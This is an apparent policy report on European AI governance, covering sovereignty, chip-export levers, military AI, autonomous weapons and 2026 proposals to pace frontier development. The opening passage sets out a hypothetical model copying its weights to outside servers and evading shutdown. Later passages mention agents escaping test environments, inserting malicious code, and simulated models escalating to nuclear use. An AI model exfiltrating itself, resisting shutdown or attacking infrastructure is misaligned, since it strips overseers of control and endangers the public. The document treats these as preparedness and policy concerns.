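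The first failure may be that the company's report comes too late. The Code classes a model copying its own weights to outside computers as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company has five days to report. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, one copy would become 16 after two days and 1,024 after five. If police and cloud companies then found 95 per cent of them, about 51 would still be running. The spread would probably be slower, because advanced models need costly specialised chips and cloud companies notice customers who do not pay. Even so, five days is a long deadline for reporting a danger that spreads through software.

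If the agent came from an unreleased model, the company might also deny that it had to report at all. Bertuzzi notes that AI companies dispute whether the AI Act applies before a product reaches the market.

An order to shut the system down would fail next, because closing an account, withdrawing the product from sale or fining the company would not affect copies the company no longer controls. An order from Washington to the developer would fail for the same reason, although American officials could still ask the country's large cloud companies to search their data centres.

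European police would have to look for the copies server by server. EU rules that took effect in August 2026 let them demand that an internet company in another member state hand over customer records, within eight hours in some emergencies. But these rules are for gathering evidence in criminal investigations, and they don't give anyone the power to turn off a foreign server. A country outside the EU might be slow to help, or might refuse because it hoped to study the agent.

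Diplomatic tools would not work either. EU governments can impose sanctions on foreign hackers or warn a hostile state that another attack will have consequences, but an AI agent has no ordinary bank account to freeze and no government to threaten. The attack might also look like Russia's work from inside a Dutch control room. If the developer stayed silent for five days, ministers might make the dangerous mistake of blaming Moscow.

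The practical help would still work, because it deals with the damage, whatever caused it. Engineers could isolate the damaged systems and run parts of the grid by hand, the Civil Protection Mechanism could send generators to hospitals, and experts from the Cybersecurity Reserve could clean infected computers. These measures would be strained if the agent attacked again each time the power returned, or struck 20 countries at once so that none had generators to spare.

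Faster defence would help against both an AI-driven attack and a system out of control. The Centre for Future Generations recommends in *AI Preparedness* that Europe use AI to defend its critical infrastructure, because security that runs at human speed cannot keep up with automated attacks. That would make a blackout less likely, though a defensive system with enough access to protect a grid could also do damage if it failed.

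It would not settle who coordinates the search for an escaped agent. Governments could agree in advance on one office to receive every report, a list of emergency contacts at cloud companies and a rule for when to disconnect a data centre. The EU-level incident arrangements that Estonia and Finland requested before the Dublin meeting could cover all three.

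## Can Europe gain influence by building its own AI or controlling chips?

In an AI emergency, an American company or the American government could often act faster than any European authority, because they control the models and most of the computers that run them. Many European politicians therefore want technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain and run key technology without depending on a foreign state or company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Europe could respond by building more of its own AI, or by using its control over chip-making machines to bargain for access to other countries' models.

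### Three ways to lose access

A supplier may decide not to serve Europe. In July 2024 the American company Meta held back new AI models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Anthropic offered the first version of Mythos to only about 200 organisations, which it chose itself, according to Constantin. Customers who never get a new model can carry on as before, although attackers may get something better. Losing a model that people already use is more disruptive. When OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought one back within days. A border agency that had spent a year testing a model could not count on the supplier to restore it.

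A government may also order the supplier to block foreign access, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it.

Such an order can affect people who never open a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may be exporting a controlled model if its software sends requests to the model automatically, or if a foreign employee can use the model indirectly. For example, a Danish engineer in the Texas office of a wind-turbine maker might put the company in breach by opening a maintenance tool that has the model built in.

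Prices or terms may change too. There seems to be no documented case of a company suddenly raising the price of an advanced model for a European government, but Washington has repeatedly changed the terms on which other countries can buy chips. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, describe several examples:

- Under President Joe Biden, the United States sorted countries into groups with different access to AI chips. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states faced stricter licensing than other EU members, although they had supported many American security policies.
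- Donald Trump's administration scrapped that rule in May 2025.
- It later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell one of its weaker chips to China, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow a much stronger chip for 25 per cent.
- Trump also said that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be only for American firms. A president who kept to that would leave Europe's new data centres with older equipment.

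In *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expects Washington to demand regulatory concessions in return for AI exports, and thinks this may tempt member states to negotiate alone. The Commission could then put a member state's chip supply at risk by enforcing the AI Act against an American company.

A customer who cannot easily leave a supplier will struggle to refuse new terms. Suppose a tax office pays €10 million a year for a model, and switching to another would cost €30 million. Over five years, the supplier could add almost €6 million a year to the bill before switching became cheaper.

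Europe can also become dependent by accepting generous offers. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, on investments and access agreements that look helpful at first but slowly weaken Europe's ability to decide for itself. The free model use that OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's biosecurity programme might become an example if officials build the programme around it.

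### What Europe plans to build

The largest plan is for AI "gigafactories", data centres big enough to train advanced models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven of them. Each would hold at least 100,000 of the newest AI chips and have about four times the computing power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened, and that the chips would still come from America. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

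Building AI in Europe is expensive. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a June Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The report also listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of them American.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in 2026 to increase demand for European cloud services and triple the EU's computing capacity. DeHavilland, a political monitoring company, reported a mixed reception for the wider package that includes the Act. Some people feared that the package would damage relations with Washington and Beijing without making Europe independent. Parliament and the Council must both approve the Act, which normally takes more than a year.

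The European Frontier AI Initiative is the nearest thing to a joint European AI laboratory, an idea discussed for years, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) described the initiative as a project of France, Germany and the Commission, due to start in early 2026 as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. In July the Commission was still collecting experts' advice on it.

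| Plan | Money | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories | About €30 billion, two-thirds of it private | Bidding opened in July; budget talks unresolved in November |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly rules for the market | A proposal, almost certainly not yet law |
| European Frontier AI Initiative | No confirmed sum | In preparation in July, after its planned start date |
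| Technological sovereignty as a whole | At least €500 billion | An estimate, with a financing proposal promised |

Von der Leyen gave the €500 billion estimate at the Dublin meeting in November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The estimate covers much more than AI, and she promised a financing proposal at the leaders' next meeting.

American companies spend far more. In February 2026 Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft it planned to invest roughly $650 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and satellites, but most goes on data centres. The gigafactory plan is worth about $34 billion over several years, almost a sixth of what Amazon alone expected to spend in one. Even the €500 billion for all of Europe's technological sovereignty is less than the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

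The timetable is also a problem. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 scientists and business leaders warned that whatever the EU leaves out of its 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035". At the end of November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The gigafactories will open only as that period ends.

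### The Commission's change of position

Von der Leyen (2025) said in *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* that Europe was in a fight for its independence. She called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence" and promised massive investment in gigafactories.

A year later she told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" and that Europe could still gain the most from it by using AI well in places such as factories, hospitals and farms. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift.

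The new position is more realistic about money. It also fits Europe's strengths, since a German machine-tool maker has production data and customers that an American AI company lacks. But it is hard to reconcile with the gigafactories, which the Commission had presented seven weeks earlier as a way to train advanced models without depending on the United States.

It also does not solve the problem of access. If Washington switched off an American model for several weeks, a hospital in Lyon could not use it during that time. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts who advised the AI Office concluded that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones. The experts thought the next one or two years could be decisive, and named computing power and energy as the most urgent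 priorities. Their findings are not the Commission's official position.

Critics disagreed about what the change meant. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not need to win the race to build the largest models, but needs enough expertise in models and hardware to keep its advantage in using AI. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute said Europe was taking digital sovereignty more seriously but had not effectively reduced its dependence. His criticism applies equally to the 2025 position, which produced plans but no gigafactories.

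### The independent strategy of September 2026

Two days before von der Leyen's second speech, a group of experts published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Seven researchers, mostly from universities and think tanks, led the drafting. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened a council of senior figures that advised them and reviewed their drafts. Its members included the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion, the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and Yoshua Bengio.

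No company paid for the work, and the few people from industry who commented on drafts had no vote or veto. Contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the strategy. One of them, Daron Acemoglu, has forecast much smaller economic effects from AI than most people who call it transformative.

The experts mainly argue that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe could develop its own models or secure access to foreign ones, and the experts focus on the second option because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. They agree with von der Leyen on this point, but unlike her, they think Europe must bargain for access, and soon, because otherwise the wealth and influence that AI creates will go elsewhere. They also name AI-assisted attacks and loss of control as threats to Europe.

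The strategy contains more than 40 recommendations. The main ones, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, and trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), are:

- Willing member states should form an alliance to secure their supply chains and use Europe's strong points in the chip industry, above all ASML.
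- Europe should raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, partly by making data centres easier to build.
- EU institutions should bring in leading AI experts and technology.
- Governments should protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats.
- Europe should become the world leader in technology for testing AI and making it safe.

To reach the 15 per cent target, Europe would have to triple its capacity if the world's total stayed the same. If the total quadruples by 2030, Europe will need twelve times its current capacity.

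Schnitzer estimates that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030. That is almost twice the 25 gigawatts of AI computing that the United States has today, by Semafor's count. Schnitzer puts the cost at around €1.3 trillion, or about €29 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the entire gigafactory plan would pay for roughly one gigawatt. Schnitzer accepts that European companies cannot raise such sums and wants the EU to attract foreign investors, but these may well be the American companies that Europe is trying to depend on less.

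Data centres in Europe would help even with American owners and chips. Washington can cut off Europeans' online access to a model within hours, but a chip that a European company already owns keeps working and could run an open-weight model in a crisis. European sites would also be useful to American companies short of electricity at home, which might give governments something to bargain with. The strategy is weaker on the value of a "guarantee", because an American company cannot promise to disobey its government. Europe would need a guarantee from Washington, or a way to penalise a broken promise.

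### Who controls Europe's levers?

The most commonly cited source of European influence is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines. But Dutch ministers cannot use the company however they like, and the EU has even less control over it.

| Lever | Who decides | Who else has influence |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's machines | ASML, within the limits of its Dutch export licences | The United States, because the machines contain American technology; Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts |
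| Export controls | National governments, under common EU rules | Washington, through diplomatic pressure |
| Investment screening | The country where the investment takes place | The Commission, which can give an opinion but not a veto |
| Economic security strategy | The Commission and the High Representative, who wrote it | Member states, which hold most of the powers it relies on |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | The Council finds that coercion exists; the Commission then proposes a response | Member states, which vet that response |

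EU law lists civilian goods with military uses, and companies need a licence from their own government to export them. Each government can also require licences for other goods to protect public security. The Netherlands did so in 2023 for some of ASML's older machines. It already required licences for the most advanced ones and has never let the company ship them to China.

That decision shows how Washington can influence European export controls. The United States had pressed the Dutch to restrict sales to China, although ASML objected. According to Calcara and Meyers, it tried to get European governments to restrict parts for the machines too, which would have affected Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF. The United States also claims legal authority over some foreign products that contain American technology, and the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from a subsidiary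 in San Diego.

Investment screening lets a government stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a sensitive company. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make every member state screen investments in fields such as AI and semiconductors, but left the final decision to national governments. Britain has its own law, which it used in 2022 to make the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell most of a factory in Wales. Screening can prevent the foreign takeover of a promising AI company, but it cannot create such companies, and a veto may leave the company without money if European investors will not fund it.

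The EU's 2023 economic security strategy sets out how to make Europe more competitive, protect its technology and work with partners, but it is not binding. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law from the same year, is stronger because it lets the EU restrict trade, investment or public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to force a change of policy. In principle, the EU could use it if the US withheld AI models until the EU weakened the AI Act. The Council would need a qualified majority, so one government could not block the decision, but several large ones could.

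### Where European and American aims differ

Europe and the United States both want to keep the most advanced chips away from hostile armies, but they disagree about much else. Calcara and Meyers find that Washington openly treats China as a threat, while EU governments have no common position. Calcara and Meyers also see three motives in American export policy: keeping technology from rivals, helping American industry and gaining concessions in trade deals. European governments share the first motive but can lose from the other two, and they worry that Washington will change its policy again as part of a bargain with Beijing.

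In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Sweden and Greece had joined by April 2026, but the EU had not. The Dutch government hesitated to join an American-led group that left out the EU. If the United States can recruit member states one at a time, the EU loses much of the advantage of negotiating as a bloc of 27.

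Chinese retaliation is another reason for caution. When the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia's headquarters in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips from the country, and carmakers ran short of simple components. The Dutch government suspended its intervention within two months. In October 2025, China also responded to new American controls by limiting its exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and this hurt European manufacturers too.

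Export controls have slowed China's chipmakers but also given them a reason to do without Western equipment. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made without ASML's best machines. Smugglers have also brought advanced chips into China through third countries. Export controls can therefore delay a rival, but they become weaker if a government uses them for years.

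### Could Europe trade machines for models?

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes in *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* that the EU use exports of chip-making machines to gain access to computing power. The idea has some force because a shortage of machines would eventually hurt American AI companies most. ASML's chief executive says the United States buys 80 per cent of advanced chips (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

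But the effect would be slow and indirect. ASML sells most of its advanced machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which would suffer first although they had done nothing wrong. Suppose the world's chipmakers have 300 of these machines and normally add 50 a year. If the Netherlands blocked all sales for a year, chipmakers would end the year with 300 machines instead of 350, about 14 per cent fewer. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster, but would also do more damage to ASML's reputation as a supplier.

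ASML has few European customers to make up for lost sales abroad. DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* quotes the company as saying it had sold "absolutely nothing" in the region in 2026. Washington could answer an embargo by cutting off American parts, AI models or cloud services, and Europe also relies on American forces for its defence. A Dutch prime minister would find it hard to justify these risks for access to a newer version of Mythos.

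In a quieter, more plausible bargain, the Netherlands could keep cooperating on export controls against China, as Washington wants, and ask in return for written guarantees that European hospitals, power companies and testing institutes will keep their access to American models. The United States would have more to lose by breaking such a promise if several countries made the bargain together, since Germany supplies essential parts and the EU controls access to a large market. A joint bargain would be close to the alliance that Schnitzer and her colleagues recommend. It would make a sudden loss of access less likely but could not rule it out.

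### Would a European frontier project add danger?

More independence for Europe would not necessarily make the world safer. If the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, another organisation building them might add to the risk.

Suppose each project independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. This figure is illustrative, because nobody knows the real one. The chance that at least one of n projects causes a disaster in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n.

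| Number of projects | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 45.5% |

An extra project adds less risk if projects tend to fail for the same reasons. For example, if every company used the same flawed training method, one more company would add little to the chance that the flaw causes a disaster somewhere. A European project that stayed a year behind the leaders might also add little risk, since the leaders would already have taken most of the same risks. But it would create another set of model weights for spies to steal.

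Supporters of a European project can reply that a careful developer might make other developers safer. It could show that a safety method works without making a model much worse, so that rivals have less excuse to avoid it. Its engineers could help European regulators judge what American companies tell them. Governments with a leading project might also have more influence in talks about international limits.

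For example, suppose two projects each have a 2 per cent yearly risk, and a more careful European project joins them with a 1 per cent risk. The combined risk falls only if the European project's influence cuts each rival's risk to below about 1.5 per cent. If the European project is as dangerous as the others, it has to halve their risks to keep the combined risk from rising. If a European project with a 1 per cent risk intensifies the race and raises each rival's risk to 2.5 per cent, the combined risk rises from 3.96 to about 5.9 per cent.

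A reduction of a quarter is a lot to expect from a newcomer that has less money than its rivals and runs on American chips. To have that much influence, it would probably need to be near the frontier, where commercial pressure to cut corners is greatest. Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, has already opposed a slowdown.

A journalist who took part in a project on Europe's future in AI takes warnings of human extinction seriously, but argues in Semafor that they should not stop Europe from developing "a safe and secure AI industry of its own". How much such an industry would add to the risk of extinction depends on what it builds. Data centres that run existing models for hospitals add almost nothing, while a laboratory that races to automate AI research could add a great deal.

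CFG wants the European Frontier AI Initiative to concentrate on more reliable models, which would be a safer use of public money than copying OpenAI. Such a laboratory could test safety methods on models somewhat behind the best and publish the methods that work. It would still depend on American and Chinese developers to adopt them, and methods that worked on its own models might not work on theirs.

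## How do European armed forces and NATO weigh AI's uses against its dangers?

European armed forces use AI to process satellite images, analyse drone footage, detect cyberattacks and organise supplies, according to the law firm CMS. Mistakes can do more harm than in civilian life. For example, a faulty model in an air-defence battery might shoot down an airliner. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, so defence ministries largely decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

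### Advantage and risk in the defence plans

In March 2025 the Commission and the High Representative published the EU's main defence plan, the *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030*. One of its seven priority areas covers military AI, quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare. The paper describes a worldwide technology race with "ample opportunity for Europe to excel in robot weapons", though only for a short time because rivals are investing heavily. It says little about accidents with such weapons. The plan includes up to €150 billion in loans to governments, with stricter conditions for complex systems such as AI, but those conditions concern Europe's control over the technology, not its safety.

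The European Commission followed this with a timetable in October 2025 and then with its *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025). It wants "agility, speed, collaboration and risk-taking" to become normal in weapons development. It has proposed a pilot fund for projects that produce results within 6 to 12 months and encouraged governments to spend at least 10 per cent of their weapons budgets on new technology. The Commission promises a "human-centric approach" to AI but does not explain what a commander must be able to see or stop.

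Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for conventional forces. It recommended a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons so that one unit could find a target and another hit it within minutes. The review is mostly about gaining a military advantage, and the Ministry of Defence deals with accidents elsewhere, mainly in a 2022 policy on responsible military AI and a 2024 directive that makes senior officials answerable for the military's use of AI.

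France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 with about €300 million a year and built it a classified supercomputer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. Germany relies more on start-ups. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved orders for strike drones from Helsing and Stark, worth roughly €540 million in total. Both governments say people must remain responsible for the use of force, but neither appears to have published a detailed assessment of how military AI could make a crisis worse.

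NATO pays more attention to safety than the EU does. In its AI strategy, revised in July 2024, it calls the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use" and asks for a network of test centres. It also says it is vital to use the new technologies "as soon as possible". One of the strategy's four aims is to speed up adoption, and another is to manage risks and protect allied technology. The strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, escalation or loss of control.

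NATO does not seem to have revised the strategy since, although AI models have changed a great deal. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the allies said they were "adopting powerful AI models".

American policy has moved away from the strategy's concerns. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that a presidential memorandum calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI and that the Pentagon increasingly rejects regulatory constraints. European governments now have less reason to assume, as they had before, that AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States will follow the principles all the allies agreed on.

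### How could military AI cause a catastrophe?

One danger is that machines leave people too little time to think. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had only seconds to decide whether it was right. They could have refused to fire but didn't, so a human veto is weak protection when time is short.

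A larger version of this accident is conjecture. Suppose a Russian jet strays into Estonian airspace, and a NATO planning system recommends moving missile launchers. A Russian system classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and recommends putting more forces on alert. After five such exchanges in half an hour, each government might believe that the other had started a war. There is no public record of military AI systems escalating a crisis in this way.

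In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and no real government had given them such power. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that today's models tend to escalate, but it gives planners a reason to test for this.

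Another danger is that several systems may make the same error. Armed forces often guard against false alarms by checking them against a second system. Suppose two warning systems each mistake 1 in 100 ambiguous events, such as a civilian rocket launch, for an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event only once in 10,000 such events. But systems that run on the same AI model may make the same mistakes, so the second could confirm the first's false alarm.

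| Errors the two systems share | Chance that both are wrong about one event | Chance of at least one joint false alarm in 50 events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 0.11% | 5.3% |
| All | 1% | 39.5% |

NATO wants its members' AI systems to work together. They could do so with different models, but only a few companies make the best ones, so many allies may end up with the same one. A fault in that model could then make their systems fail together. There is no public case of two military warning systems failing together because of a shared AI model, but ordinary software has caused this kind of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals across Europe on the same day.

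Such an error would be most dangerous in nuclear warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. He was right, and sunlight reflected off clouds had probably triggered the alarm. The system was not AI in the modern sense. An AI model might have avoided the mistake, or it might have made the same one and added a persuasive explanation that made the alarm harder to reject.

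Military use could also make loss of control more likely. One condition that Bengio and colleagues listed for it is enough access to do serious harm, and an agent that runs an army's communications would have that access. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were mostly being tested, but if an agent on a military network did the same, an enemy could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. This too is conjecture, but agents already have the abilities it requires, and a government would only have to give them the access.

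### Human control of British and French nuclear weapons

In its 2022 policy, the British government promised to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That year, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

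The joint promise is stronger than the British one because it includes the word "informing". A prime minister who personally gives the order but relies on an AI summary that wrongly reports an attack has control only in name. Neither promise rules out AI in warning systems, and no inspector can check whether governments keep these promises. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

How Britain and France deploy their nuclear weapons may protect people more than the promises do. Each keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles hidden at sea, which could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Their leaders therefore do not have to decide whether to retaliate within minutes of a warning, and have less reason to let a machine decide. AI could weaken this protection if it helped an enemy find the submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors, but there is no public evidence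 that any country can track them reliably.

### Autonomous weapons after the November conference

The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Simple versions, such as naval guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles, have long existed. Newer ones could search a wide area for vehicles or people to attack.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. At a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. A group of government experts will instead draft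 a text in 2027 and 2028, and only then will the parties decide whether it should be binding.

European governments differ on what they want:

- Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to a group of seven states that led the push for a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.
- France and Germany have favoured a two-part approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest.
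- Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient, and says it has no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons.

The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the result. Three days earlier, it had warned in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that governments must act now to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Both reactions are understandable, since the experts now have a clear task and a deadline, but any one government can still block the outcome.

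Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But Russia never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would probably face the same problem. It would also do little about AI that only advises commanders, which could be more dangerous in a nuclear crisis than a drone that picks its own targets.

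### Who checks military AI?

The laws of war apply to AI as they do to any other means of fighting. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review new weapons before they use them. Practice varies, but a review typically involves these steps:

1. Engineers describe what the weapon does, how it was tested and how often it failed.
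2. Lawyers check whether any treaty bans it outright.
3. They consider whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects.
4. They approve it, reject it or restrict its use, for example to areas without civilians.

Governments review their own weapons, usually in secret, and most have never published a review. The process suits a missile that stays the same for 20 years better than software that changes every fortnight, which would go through about four new versions during a two-month review. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers a program that recommends targets but does not fire. An army could therefore connect a general-purpose model to its planning system without a weapons review.

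NATO's six principles of responsible use apply more widely. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to preventing loss of control, because it requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. But the principles are a political commitment, and each ally judges its own compliance.

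NATO's plans for testing have become firmer. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that in 2021 the alliance wrote only that national test centres "could support" its plans, whereas in 2024 it committed to using a network of them. These centres can tell an army whether a system works, but they are not independent inspectors, and no outside body has the right to examine a military model as the AI Office can examine a commercial one. Parliaments and auditors can ask questions, but they rarely have the engineers or security clearances to check the answers.

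### Will Russia wait?

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that Russia is learning from the war in Ukraine every week and will not wait for Europe to finish its legal reviews. Their best evidence is an American think tank's estimate, cited by the European Commission, that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army without this technology would need about five times as many drones to score the same number of hits.

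However, this evidence comes from a narrow use, in which the AI typically steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight after Russian jamming has cut the pilot's signal. Higher hit rates are little help in judging whether a general-purpose model should plan a campaign or interpret a missile warning.

Ukraine's success also involved testing. Its manufacturers try out equipment at the front, hear from soldiers what went wrong and change the design within weeks. A European army at peace gets no such feedback, so a fault in its command software might stay hidden until the first day of a war.

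Poor testing can weaken an army in more obvious ways. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Stark's strike drone missed its target in all four attempts during British and German trials. An army is far better off discovering such a failure in trials than during an invasion of Lithuania.

Even an accurate system can mislead its users. Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. In an area with 50 military and 950 civilian vehicles, it would flag about 48 of each. An army that fired at every vehicle it flagged would kill civilians and waste half its missiles.

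The argument about Russia is therefore strong for cheap drones, where failures are frequent, limited and quick to fix, but weak for nuclear warning and high-level command, where a single failure could be irreversible and there are few real cases to learn from. A false alarm is just as dangerous however fast Russia moves. European defence plans rarely distinguish between these uses when they call for speed.

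### Ten days of slower satellite links

In October 2026 SpaceX restricted Starshield, the military version of its Starlink satellite service, through which many Ukrainian drones send video and receive commands. Around 14 October the terminals stopped working at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Jet-powered drones could no longer use the service. A Ukrainian communications specialist said that the armed forces had received no warning and that several missions had failed as a result.

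SpaceX restored the old speeds on 24 October. Its owner, Elon Musk, had first said that the American government decided such limits. He then wrote that his company had enforced its own terms, according to *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026). Ukrainian and European officials could not plan around a restriction when they did not know who had ordered it.

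The dispute was about satellites, but an army that rents an AI model over the internet faces the same risk. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. They are far from that now. Carolan cites a BBC report that the planned European alternative to Starlink is not due until 2029.

Dependence on foreign suppliers may also encourage armies to give weapons more autonomy. A drone that needs a human pilot stops working when someone jams or restricts its link, while one that chooses its own targets can keep operating. Russian jamming has already pushed Ukraine towards drones with more autonomy. Unreliable suppliers give European governments another reason to adopt them, even governments that want a person to approve every strike.

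## Could Europe help slow or limit the development of advanced AI?

European defence plans mostly call for armies to adopt AI faster, but in September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that the most capable models should improve more slowly. Supporters call this deliberate slowing "pacing", and its aim is to let safety work keep up.

### The speech of 16 September

In her annual September speech to the European Parliament, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) began with war, trade and energy in what she called "an openly hostile world". She then warned, as Soares and Jahangir report, that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She called self-improving models a growing danger and mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code.

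She relied heavily on what the companies had told her. She said their chief executives thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI systems that help to build their own successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Three weeks earlier she had described AI as "an economic and technological battle", according to The National (2026).

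Von der Leyen made two promises. She would invite the "main frontier labs" to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The EU would also work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on three tasks:

- Evaluation means testing what a model can do.
- Verification means checking that a company or country keeps to a limit it has accepted.
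- Early warning means telling partners quickly about a dangerous ability or an incident. For example, British testers who saw a model copy itself to an outside server would tell Brussels and Ottawa the same day.

The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech's initiatives, lists these plans under "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence" rather than "Europe's security". It quotes von der Leyen saying that Europe will never unlock AI's possibilities without addressing the risks, so she was presenting safety partly as a condition for growth.

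### Where the phrase came from

On 12 September, four days before the speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that made the phrase popular. Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He expected progress to still seem fast under his proposal.

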